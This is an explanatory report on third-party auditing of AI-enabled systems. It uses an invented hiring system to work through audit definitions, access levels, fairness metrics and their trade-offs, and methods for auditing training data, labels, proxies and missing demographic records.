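# Third-party auditing of AI-enabled systems: what auditors need from each component

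## What a third-party audit is and what an AI-enabled system consists of

In a third-party audit of an AI-enabled system, a body independent of those who build, sell or use the system examines it against stated criteria. An AI-enabled system is a product or service in which a trained model does part of the work, such as the software a bank uses to sort loan requests or an employer uses to sort job applications. Auditors ask ethical and legal questions, such as whether the system puts some group of people at a disadvantage or whether anyone catches its mistakes.

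Auditing is long established in finance and workplace safety but new in AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) recounts a well-known early case, in which the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that the US justice system uses to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found bias against defendants of colour. New York City, California and the European Union have since passed laws on AI audits and related assessments, but *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) still lists the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's problems.

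### Who audits whom

The general vocabulary comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the auditee, the organisation under examination, meets the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements that can come from a statute, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policies. The auditor compares the evidence against these criteria, and the result is called a finding.

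An audit criterion must be a claim that records or measurements could show to be true or false. "The system is ethical" does not meet this requirement. "The system passes applicants from two groups at similar rates" comes closer, but someone still has to define "similar" and choose among several measures of fairness.

ISO also classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the auditee, typically as its customer. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body, or a government agency or regulator.

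The words "on its behalf" arguably cover a consultant whom a software company hires to examine its product and who reports only to that company. The consultant's work would then be a first-party audit, even if the company's website later calls it independent. Payment alone doesn't make an audit first-party, since auditees commonly pay certification bodies too. That practice is one reason why *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing the leading AI companies, proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

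The AI literature uses "third party" more loosely than ISO does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party. Read literally, this includes employees of the same company who work on other teams. This report uses the stricter sense, in which a third party is independent of every organisation that builds, sells or uses the system.

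Third-party audits are meant to address the weaknesses of internal ones. According to Verma and colleagues, companies seldom share the results of internal audits, their methods differ between organisations, and the public does not regard the verdicts as independent. Internal auditors do have the advantage of being able to examine a system while their colleagues are still building it. An outsider who arrives after launch may find a fault that has already harmed people and will keep harming them until someone repairs it.

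### Auditability

Auditors depend on the evidence that a system leaves behind. Verma and colleagues call the relevant property auditability, which is the capacity of a system and the processes behind it to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against standards set in advance. They distinguish it from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its results. People often confuse auditability with these two properties, but a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable.

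A system can have some of the properties of transparency, explainability and auditability without having all three. A company might publish a full description of its hiring model but delete every applicant's score after a day, so nobody could check how the model treated last year's applicants. Another company might use a neural network that its own engineers cannot explain, but keep every application, score and outcome. An auditor could then count how many applicants from each group the network passed, but could not tell from the count what caused any difference. This is roughly why Verma and colleagues still treat transparency and explainability as important contributors to auditability.

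*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024), a blueprint for tools that would audit AI systems continuously, offers a definition of auditability that is easier to apply. It defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts that answer concrete questions about an AI system. An artefact is a piece of evidence, which may be static, like a design document that seldom changes, or dynamic, like the log of a running system. The questions range from who created a model to which measures its developers took against bias. One of the two industrial projects behind the blueprint concerned a platform that pools health data for researchers. An auditor of that platform might ask whether the software had evaluated users' consent when it collected the data, and the relevant artefact was the result from the platform's consent management.

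Under this definition, a system is auditable only for a given question. Auditors of the health platform could answer the question about consent but might still be unable to tell whether its analyses work equally well for women and men. Waltersdorfer and colleagues warn that tracking everything is seldom feasible and creates problems of privacy and opacity, so someone has to work out beforehand what auditors will want to know.

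Auditability here means the degree to which a system produces, keeps and exposes the evidence an audit needs. A system can fall short by never recording a score, by recording it and then deleting it, or by keeping it where the auditor isn't allowed to look.

### Audit and assurance

Some writers would call much of this work assurance. Kim and colleagues take the distinction from business accounting, where an audit verifies a company's statements and records, and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. In their account of AI, audits look at outcomes, while assurance also looks at the process that led to them. Assurance continues throughout the system's life, whereas audits mostly happen after deployment. Audits are also more punitive because they establish what is wrong, while assurance involves working with the people responsible to reduce the risks. On this view, an audit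 is one large element of assurance.

This distinction is sensible, but usage does not follow it. ISO's guidance covers audits of management systems, which consist largely of processes, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have used "audit" for end-to-end examinations of how an AI system came about. An auditor of a hiring system would also need to look beyond outcomes, because whether a pass mark is defensible depends partly on how someone chose it. So "audit" below covers both outcomes and processes, before or after launch, as long as the auditor compares evidence with stated criteria.

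### More than a model

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Its text, in *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components that do not constitute AI systems on their own and need further components, such as a user interface. The distinction matters legally because, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), frameworks such as the AI Act seek to give model providers and system providers distinct obligations.

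Evaluators have still concentrated on the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, and kept 58. Hiring was an application area in 12.1% of these, second only to healthcare among specific fields. The database searches date from November 2024, so newer work may have shifted the balance. Even in this selected group, many documents equate a model's accuracy with a system's performance. One claims to audit systems that classify melanoma but reports only model-level measures, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases the model detects).

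### The hiring example

The worked example throughout this report is an invented system that an employer runs to handle job applications. Applicants belong to group A or group B, which can stand for any two groups that the law protects from unequal treatment.

The system stores past applications and recruiters' decisions on them, and the employer trained a scoring model on this data. When a new application arrives, an eligibility rule rejects it unless the applicant has worked without a break for the past two years. The model scores each remaining application from 0 to 1, and those that reach a threshold of 0.6 go forward. A text filter withholds passages it classes as abusive or too personal for a recruiter to see. The recruiter looks at the results on a screen and decides whom to invite. An agent, here meaning a language model that can act through other software, writes to the candidates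 and books the interviews. A log records events along the way.

The employer buys the agent from a supplier. The European Commission considers that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface. The hiring system therefore contains another AI system, which the employer did not build and may know little about. If the employer examines the supplier, that is a second-party audit. A third-party auditor of the hiring system has no stake in either company.

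| Component | What it does | An ethical question about it | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored applications | Hold the past applications and decisions from which the model learned | Do the old decisions carry prejudice against group B into the model? | The records, with group membership where the law allows it; notes on who collected and labelled them |
| Eligibility rule | Rejects applicants without two years of unbroken work | Does the rule shut out parents and carers for no good reason? | The exact rule and its past versions; rejections by group; the employer's reasons for it |
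| Scoring model and threshold | Score each application and pass those at 0.6 or above | Do equally qualified applicants from A and B have the same chance of passing? | Scores and outcomes for real and test applications, with a separate measure of qualification; the record of how the employer chose 0.6 |
| Text filter | Withholds abusive or very personal passages | Does the filter hide harmless text from one group more often, perhaps because of dialect? | The filter's settings; samples of withheld and passed text, with independent human judgements of each |
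| Recruiter and screen | The screen shows the results; the recruiter decides whom to invite | Does the recruiter weigh each case or simply follow the score? | The screen as recruiters see it; time spent on each case; how often recruiters depart from the score |
| Event log | Records what each part did, and when | Could a rejected applicant learn which step led to the rejection? | Complete entries for a sample of applications; proof that nobody has altered them |
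| Bought-in agent | Writes to candidates and books interviews | Do all candidates get the same information and the same choice of times? | Messages and calendar entries; the employer's instructions to the agent; the supplier's test results and version history |

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses layers to divide a similar system, a service that makes hiring decisions from job applications and interview recordings. The layers range from the trained model and its training data through operating systems and databases to hardware, including the cameras that record the interviews. They also include the service around the technology, for instance whether job seekers learn that an AI is involved. Layers are useful for listing what a system contains, but following an application from step to step, as the table does, makes it easier to find the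 point where the system rejected an applicant.

That point may not be the model. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply. The eligibility rule lets through 800 from group A and 500 from group B, and the model then passes half of each, 400 and 250. An auditor who tests only the model finds that it passes 50% of the applicants who reach it from each group, but the whole system passes 40% of group A and 25% of group B.

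Auditing component by component can miss failures that occur where components connect, even when each component works. Davis and colleagues give the example of patient records that pick up formatting errors on their way to a diagnostic model. In the hiring system, the application form might record experience in months while the model expects years, and each would pass its own test. Aerospace auditors test the whole system for such faults, and an AI auditor needs end-to-end tests for the same reason.

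Auditors also benefit from a map of how the components connect. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to explain how software components build on or feed into each other. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the rules for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027 for most such systems and on 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. Until then, an auditor may have to draw the map from interviews and source code.

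### Levels of access

An auditor can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor submits inputs, such as a test application, and sees only the outputs, such as "forward" or "reject". Grey-box access adds scores or probabilities, so the auditor also learns, for example, that the application scored 0.58 and narrowly missed the threshold. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numerical values it acquired in training) and the activations that a particular input produces.

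Authors define levels of access differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count a limited view of a network's inner activations as grey-box access. Goyal and colleagues treat access as a spectrum that starts with the output, then adds the raw score and then the network's hidden layers, one at a time. They find that the value of each step depends on what the auditor is trying to establish.

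Much of the evidence in the table lies outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and internal evaluation findings. They also point out that black-box access obscures which subsystems an AI system contains, so an auditor cannot study a filter separately from the rest. An auditor who can only send test applications to the hiring system would see a rejection but could not tell whether the eligibility rule, the threshold or the recruiter caused it.

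## Turning ethical principles into criteria that can be checked

Organisations usually state their ethical commitments as principles. By 2021 more than 75 governments, companies, universities and other bodies had published ethical guidelines for AI. According to *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021), these guidelines broadly converge on beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it). An auditor cannot test a hiring system for justice until someone has decided what the system must do to count as just.

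Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether the past or present behaviour of a person, organisational unit or technical system is consistent with relevant principles or norms. Schiff et al. (2024), who interviewed 34 people in the field for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, report that auditors often take their criteria from a company's own AI principles, industry standards or best practices because regulation has been limited. Mökander and colleagues confine the term to what an organisation ought to do beyond obeying the law, but auditors need to turn vague legal duties into checkable criteria in much the same way as vague principles.

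### From principle to verdict

To make an ethical principle checkable, someone first turns it into a claim about a particular system, then turns the claim into a criterion by fixing a measure, a population, a period and a pass mark. The auditor works out which components are responsible for meeting the criterion and obtains evidence from them. The auditor may find that the system meets the criterion, that it fails, or that the evidence does not allow a conclusion.

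In 2021, the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca had partly turned its ethical principles into criteria that could be checked. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe observing the company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit by an outside firm. (AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, as the paper discloses.) The company had published its principles in November 2020, including one that its use of data and AI should be fair. An internal compliance document then expanded "fair" into two statements. AstraZeneca would "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets", and it would treat people and communities "fairly and equitably" in how it designed and ran its AI systems and in how their outcomes were distributed among people.

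These statements are more concrete than the principle, but neither is a criterion yet. A company can try to use inclusive data and fail, and the second statement explains "fair" with the word "fairly". Auditors can still use them to decide what to examine. The statement about datasets led the auditors to ask employees how they had collected, cleaned and processed the training data. This worked only for systems that AstraZeneca had trained itself. Neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data its suppliers had used, and one employee had tried and failed to get a partner's data.

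The statement about outcomes was harder to check. The auditors interviewed managers and developers and reviewed sample documents, but did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs in detail, so they could not determine how outcomes differed between people. Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less access to proprietary data and can improve systems that the company has yet to build, but they concede that it cannot verify claims about the effects of self-learning systems over time. The auditors also relied on the business to select projects for closer review because AstraZeneca had no inventory of its AI systems, and an auditee that selects the sample can leave out the worst cases, even unintentionally.

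Suppose the employer in the hiring example adopts the same principle and takes it all the way to a verdict.

| Step | Result in the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Principle | The employer treats applicants fairly |
| Claim | Applicants from groups A and B have similar chances of reaching a recruiter |
| Criterion | Over the past calendar year, the lower group's rate of reaching a recruiter was at least 80% of the higher group's |
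| Responsible components | The eligibility rule, and the scoring model with its threshold |
| Evidence | Log entries for every application that year, matched with group membership |
| Verdict | Not met: 40% of group A and 25% of group B reached a recruiter, and 25/40 is 62.5% |

The result depends heavily on the middle steps. If the employer had held only the scoring model responsible, the verdict would have been "met", because the model passes half of the applicants who reach it from each group. If the log had left out applications that the eligibility rule rejected, the auditor could not have reached a verdict. The claim is also narrower than the principle, because it doesn't cover what happens after an application reaches the recruiter or whether the applicants who got through deserved to.

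### Formulas for fairness

Auditors can measure fairness in many ways, and Mökander and Floridi mention a list of over 20 metrics. The metrics below are common and can all be used on the hiring system. A "positive" is an applicant whom the system passes, so a true positive (TP) is a qualified applicant whom it passes and a false positive (FP) is an unqualified one whom it passes. A true negative (TN) is an unqualified applicant whom the system rejects, and a false negative (FN) is a qualified one whom it rejects.

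| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | passed / applied | Share of a group that passes |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate | How the group fares relative to the most successful one |
| Fairness gap | selection rate of A − selection rate of B | Difference in percentage points |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unqualified applicants who pass |
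| False-negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of passed applicants who are qualified |

The 80% pass mark in the example comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US guidelines on employee selection. An impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer may then have to show that the selection procedure is related to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gives a projected effective date of January 2027. If the guidelines are withdrawn, an auditor could still use 0.8, but someone would need to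 justify it on other grounds.

The ratio between two selection rates and the gap between them can lead to different conclusions. Selection rates of 40% and 25% give a gap of 15 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.625, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 90% and 75% give the same gap but a ratio of 0.83, which passes. At rates of 4% and 2.5% the ratio is again 0.625, although the gap is only 1.5 points, and with few applicants a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

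An auditor can calculate selection rates knowing only who applied and who passed. To calculate error rates, the auditor also needs to know who was qualified, which is hard to establish for people the employer never interviewed.

### Why the criteria conflict

It would be convenient to require a system to do well on every measure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, used an identity that rules this out in most cases. It follows from the definitions above. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the system passes pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone who passes, so the number of false positives must be pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified people gives the false-positive rate:

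FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only p / (1 − p) can differ. Groups with different base rates must then have different false-positive rates, unless the system never passes an unqualified person. The table shows this for 1,000 applicants from each group, with a base rate of 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
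| Qualified, passed | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, passed | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 400 | 640 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Applicants who pass are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and qualified applicants in both groups have an 80% chance of passing. But an unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to pass as one from group B. The impact ratio is 0.6, so the system also fails the four-fifths rule.

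The employer could equalise the false-positive rates by letting through 140 unqualified applicants from group B instead of 60. The PPV for group B would then fall to 240/380, or about 0.63, and recruiters might learn to distrust a pass from that group. The impact ratio would rise to 0.76, which is still too low.

A more accurate model reduces the conflict. With a PPV of 0.95 and the same FNR, the false-positive rates would be about 4% and 2%, and fewer people would care about the difference. However, the identity takes the base rates as given, and in hiring they are suspect. If "qualified" means "someone whom past recruiters would have invited", and those recruiters were prejudiced against group B, then the 0.3 base rate partly reflects their prejudice. An auditor who accepted it could find equal PPVs and equal false-negative rates in a system that treated group B badly.

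### Who may choose

Someone therefore has to choose between the criteria, and the choice affects who bears the errors. Equal PPVs suit recruiters, who can trust a pass equally for applicants from any group. Equal false-negative rates protect qualified applicants. Equal selection rates appeal to people who doubt the employer's measure of qualification, because these rates don't depend on it.

An auditor has to use any criterion the law prescribes. Mökander and colleagues leave the choice of other criteria largely to the organisation. They think it naive to expect anyone to resolve the disagreements of moral philosophy before building a system, and they hold that an audit can use any predefined principles that are coherent and justifiable, including the organisation's own. They also warn of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks principles from different sources to justify what it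 already does. For example, the employer in the table could pass by defining fairness as equal PPVs after seeing the figures.

Scarpino (2023) argues in *Designing Ethical Systems By Auditing Ethics* that no single moral framework can serve as the standard, so auditors should examine how an organisation makes its ethical decisions. They would check whether the reviewers come from varied backgrounds, understand the system and whom it affects, and document their decisions. This would expose an employer who had never discussed the choice, but it would do little about one who consulted the right people, documented everything and still chose badly.

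The auditor seems poorly placed to choose the criterion, having no mandate from the applicants or the employer. It would be better for the employer to choose it in writing, with reasons, after hearing from applicants in both groups and before anyone calculates the results. The auditor can then check the date and the reasons, and report the results under the rejected criteria too, so that readers who would have chosen differently can judge for themselves. Current practice falls short of this. Schiff et al. found that AI ethics audits tend to lack both robust stakeholder involvement and external reporting.

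### Grading what has no formula

Kim and colleagues designed their third-party framework partly for questions that auditors cannot answer from selection rates, such as whether the employer asked applicants what they needed and whether anyone could switch the model off if it did harm.

The auditor begins by identifying the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities that the system affects. A responsibility matrix records how involved each role was at each stage of the system's life, from deciding what it is for to monitoring it in use. This helps the auditor decide whom to question about what. The auditor interviews people in each role and collects data, source code, models and documents.

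The auditor then fills in a maturity matrix, a rubric with 41 subcategories such as data collection, guidance for end-users and risk management. Each subcategory gets two grades, one for the team's process, based mainly on the interviews, and one for the outcome, based on the collected material. The possible grades are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading. For risk management, the process is Lagging if the team has not considered how to respond when the model causes harm. An Industry-Leading outcome requires, among other things, real-time monitoring and a tested procedure for rolling the model back.

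The report template turns the 82 grades into one of four ratings for each stage and for the whole system:

1. The auditor did not have adequate access.
2. Access was adequate, but at least one grade was Lagging.
3. The lowest grade was Basic.
4. Every grade was Intermediate or better.

The weakest stage determines the overall rating, so good paperwork in one area cannot make up for a failure in another. But "inadequate access" ranks below a failure, even though it sounds less damning. An employer that had a serious fault in its model and also withheld a document about its data would therefore be rated "inadequate access" overall, and a reader would have to look at the separate stages to find the fault.

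Kim and colleagues piloted the framework on two systems. The first was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already taken out of service. Interviews with four employees showed that the firm had built it largely because leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was technically feasible. One of its designers said that they had built something nobody was asking for. The second system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. Seven people took part, and one of the end-users wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people but had no way to get it. The agency had gone through three development teams, and some knowledge of earlier decisions was lost when people left.

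These findings are useful, and a test of the model alone would have missed them. But the pilots were a limited trial of the framework. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they could not properly test the half of the matrix that grades outcomes. They also based the matrix partly on interviews about the tagging tool, then applied it to the same tool. Nobody from the affected communities took part in either pilot, and one end-user doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

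The researchers also interviewed six experts in auditing, assurance or governance, whom they found through their professional networks and by referral. After a presentation of about ten minutes, the experts judged the framework broadly complete and easy for a professional to learn, but some wanted changes for companies that use other firms' models, and one found it too high-level. Practitioners are well placed to make such comments, but opinions formed after a short presentation cannot establish whether two auditors would give the same system the same grades. Three of the experts expected errors, with inconsistent judgement among the possible causes. The interviews also cannot establish whether systems improve after an audit, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge would take a randomised study over a long period.

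### What measurement leaves out

Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, objects that auditors begin with a preset list of values, turn them into metrics or statements, and apply these after developers have built the system. An auditor who works this way may overlook a harm that the list doesn't cover, and misses the everyday decisions through which developers' own values enter a system, such as which alternatives they considered and why they dropped them. Wu's example is AstraZeneca's two statements about fairness. Wu says the auditor wrote them, but Mökander and Floridi say they came from the company's own compliance document. If anything, this strengthens the objection, because the company being audited would then have drawn up the list of things to look for.

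Three years before Wu's article, Mökander and colleagues wrote that the purpose of ethics-based auditing is to make visible the values a system already embodies and to prompt developers and managers to deliberate about them. It does not try to codify ethics or tell them what to do, and it cannot guarantee a morally good outcome. The AstraZeneca audit partly supports this view. The auditors used open-ended questions instead of a yes-or-no checklist, and Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most fruitful when auditors and in-house experts argued about how to measure the properties of particular models. They conclude that the main purpose of metrics is to prompt such deliberation, not to decide whether a system is ethical.

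This is a good defence of auditing for a company that wants to improve. It is less help to a rejected applicant or a regulator, who needs to know whether the system met a standard and gains little from hearing that the audit led to a good discussion. A third-party auditor has to give a verdict, and so has to accept part of Wu's objection, that the verdict covers only the stated criteria. Open-ended interviews can partly make up for this if the auditor reports problems that fall outside the criteria.

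Wu proposes an "ethnographic audit trail", a record that an observer keeps while the developers work. Wu tried this kind of observation between October and December 2023 at a non-governmental organisation that was building an AI tool to report on conferences. In the hiring example, such a record might show who suggested the threshold of 0.6, what other values the team considered, and whether anyone asked how the threshold would affect group B. An auditor who arrives after launch can ask about these decisions, but the people who remember them may have left.

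## Auditing the data

If past recruiters were prejudiced against group B, the scoring model in the hiring example has probably learned their prejudice. A test that compares its scores with their decisions would not reveal this, so an auditor has to examine the data too.

The data in an AI-enabled system include the records used to train and test the model and any documents the system searches to answer questions. Suppose the hiring system's agent answers candidates' questions by searching a folder of company policies. If the folder holds an outdated policy on parental leave, candidates who ask about it will get wrong answers even though the model works as it should.

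| What the auditor needs | What the auditor can learn from it | Example from the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and consent records | Where the data came from and on what legal basis the employer uses them | Did past applicants know that their applications would train a model? |
| Collection and labelling instructions | What a label meant to the people who assigned it | "Qualified" may only mean "invited by a recruiter" |
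| Processing history | Which records or fields someone removed, merged, filled in or generated | A cleaning step may have dropped people with career breaks |
| Sampled records | Whether the data match their description | Do stored work histories agree with the original applications? |
| Split between training and test data | Whether the test measured performance on new cases | One person's two applications may fall on both sides |
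| Contents of any searched store | What the system can tell people now, and how old the information is | The policy on parental leave |

*AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), a proposal for government-mandated audits, describes a hypothetical insurer whose customers complain about high premiums in some parts of town. The auditor reproduces the problem with test applications but finds the cause only in the data, which date from a time when those areas had more young drivers and accidents. Every record in such a dataset could be correct, so an auditor has to check the dates as well as the contents. Farley and Lansang also want auditors to examine synthetic data, computer-generated records that supplement or replace real ones, as closely as the AI system itself. Generating them can add a bias that the real records did not have.

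### Datasheets and the records behind them

A datasheet documents a dataset, including its purpose, its contents, who collected and labelled it, and which uses suit it. An auditor can use a datasheet alone to learn what the auditee claims, spot gaps and contradictions, and work out whom to interview. If the employer's datasheet defined "qualified" as "invited by a recruiter", that would already be a serious finding. But the auditor could not tell from the datasheet whether applicants really consented or whether recruiters followed their instructions.

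The auditor can check such claims by sampling in two directions, as financial auditors do. The auditor first picks 100 training records at random and asks for the original application, the consent notice and the recruiter's decision behind each. This can expose records that someone altered or invented. If all 100 are in order, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the records are faulty, because if 3% were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty records only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

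The auditor then picks 100 applications from the recruitment files and looks for them in the training data. If 12 are missing and all 12 applicants had career breaks, a cleaning step probably removed them. The employer should also be able to prove that the model was trained on this dataset, for instance with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file.

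Auditors often have little documentation to sample. Verma and colleagues report that developers, who may be working on several projects at once, tend to regard documenting data as time-consuming and optional. As a result, auditors cannot validate datasets rigorously, and poor labelling goes unnoticed, especially in datasets from outside vendors.

### Coverage, labels and overlap

To test coverage, the auditor first identifies the people the system affects. In the hiring example, these are current applicants, who may differ from those who applied when the employer collected the data. The auditor counts each group among current applicants and in the training data, then repeats the count for combinations such as older women in group B.

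Suppose group B makes up 30% of applicants but only 800 of the 10,000 training records, and 20 of those 800 are women over 50. The model has had little chance to learn what a good application from such a woman looks like, and an error rate based on 20 people would be close to meaningless. For this reason, Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, excluded groups with fewer than 25 test records from the calculations. That is sensible, but an auditor who does the same should name the excluded groups, or readers may assume the system works for them.

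Even with good coverage, the labels may be wrong. An auditor can test them by independent relabelling:

1. Draw a random sample of rejected applicants, say 200 from each group.
2. Remove the recruiters' decisions, the names and other signs of group membership.
3. Have at least two qualified people judge each application separately, using the written instructions.
4. Check how often these reviewers agree with each other, then how often they agree with the old labels in each group.

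If the reviewers consider 20 of 200 rejected applicants from group A qualified and 50 of 200 from group B, the recruiters were apparently wrong about 10% of the group A applicants and 25% of the group B applicants. This would be strong evidence of prejudice in the labels. If the reviewers often disagree with each other, the instructions are probably too vague to support a verdict.

Some agreement is due to chance. Two reviewers who each accept 30% of applications at random would agree on 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If the reviewers agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

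To test for overlap, the auditor looks for records that appear in both the training and the test data, then for near-copies, such as two applications from the same person. The model may get these right only because it memorized them. If 20% of the test records overlap, and the model is right on 98% of those but only 80% of the rest, the employer would report an accuracy of 83.6%, though 80% is the better guide to the model's accuracy on new applicants. The auditor can remove the overlapping records and repeat the test, or use applications that arrived after training ended.

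### A test set with faulty answers

OpenAI found both faulty labels and overlap in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare their models. A model proposes a change to some software, and automated tests check whether the change is correct, so the tests serve as the labels. OpenAI had compiled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 earlier problems. For the audit, described in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

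The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI selected. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem never mentioned, such as a function name, and so rejected correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty.

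To check whether models had been trained on the test problems, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the text for some of the problems, so they had seen those problems in training. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected this exposure, and stopped reporting the scores. Auditors can question models this way without access to the training data, but a model that fails to reproduce a problem may still have been trained on it.

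This was a first-party audit, and OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but it published examples that outsiders can check. The audit also gives reason to be cautious about labels in general, since three reviewers per problem had missed flaws that a larger panel later found. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that set in a similar way.

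### Proxies for protected traits

Deleting group membership from the hiring data would not stop the model from treating the groups differently, because a postcode, a school or a gap in employment can act as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected trait. To look for proxies, the auditor trains a simple classifier to predict each applicant's group from the fields that the scoring model uses. If the groups are equally large and the classifier is right 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, these fields contain a lot of information about group membership. The auditor then removes one field at a time to find out which ones contribute most to the classifier's accuracy.

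This test shows only that the model could tell the groups apart. The auditor still has to check whether the scores depend on the suspect field and whether that field is legitimately relevant to the job.

The auditor also has to decide which groups to compare. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of software that detects toxic language, where dialect may matter most for performance but a legal audit may have to examine protected groups. The auditor faces the same choice with the hiring system's text filter.

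### When nobody recorded the groups

Most of these tests require auditors to know each person's group, which auditees often cannot tell them. Tomar mentions institutions that never collected the information, people who decline to give it, and inconsistent records. Sometimes the law forbids asking. US lenders, for example, generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026).

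The most direct solution is to ask applicants which group they belong to, on a form that recruiters never see. People usually know their own group better than anyone else, but those who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer. An auditor can compare the selection rates of people who answered and people who did not. If the system passed 35% of those who answered and 20% of those who did not, the missing answers are not a random sample, and a fairness gap calculated only from the people who answered could be far off.

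Tomar tested a related problem by hiding group labels from procedures that try to make a model fairer. The recommended procedure changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also altered the sample of records. An auditor who reports how far missing labels changed a result should therefore also report how much it varies between ordinary reruns. Tomar used the complete labels to measure the gaps between groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much missing labels distort the measurement itself.

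When people have not stated their group, auditors can infer it from names and places. A common method in the US, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the share of people with a surname who belong to each group with the share of each group who live in the area:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and that 0.3% of all members of B and 0.1% of all members of A live in a certain area. The probability that a resident of the area with this surname belongs to group B is 0.4 × 0.003 / (0.4 × 0.003 + 0.6 × 0.001), or about 67%. An auditor who labels all such people "B" will mislabel a third of them. The formula assumes that surname and area are independent within each group, which is false when relatives live near each other.

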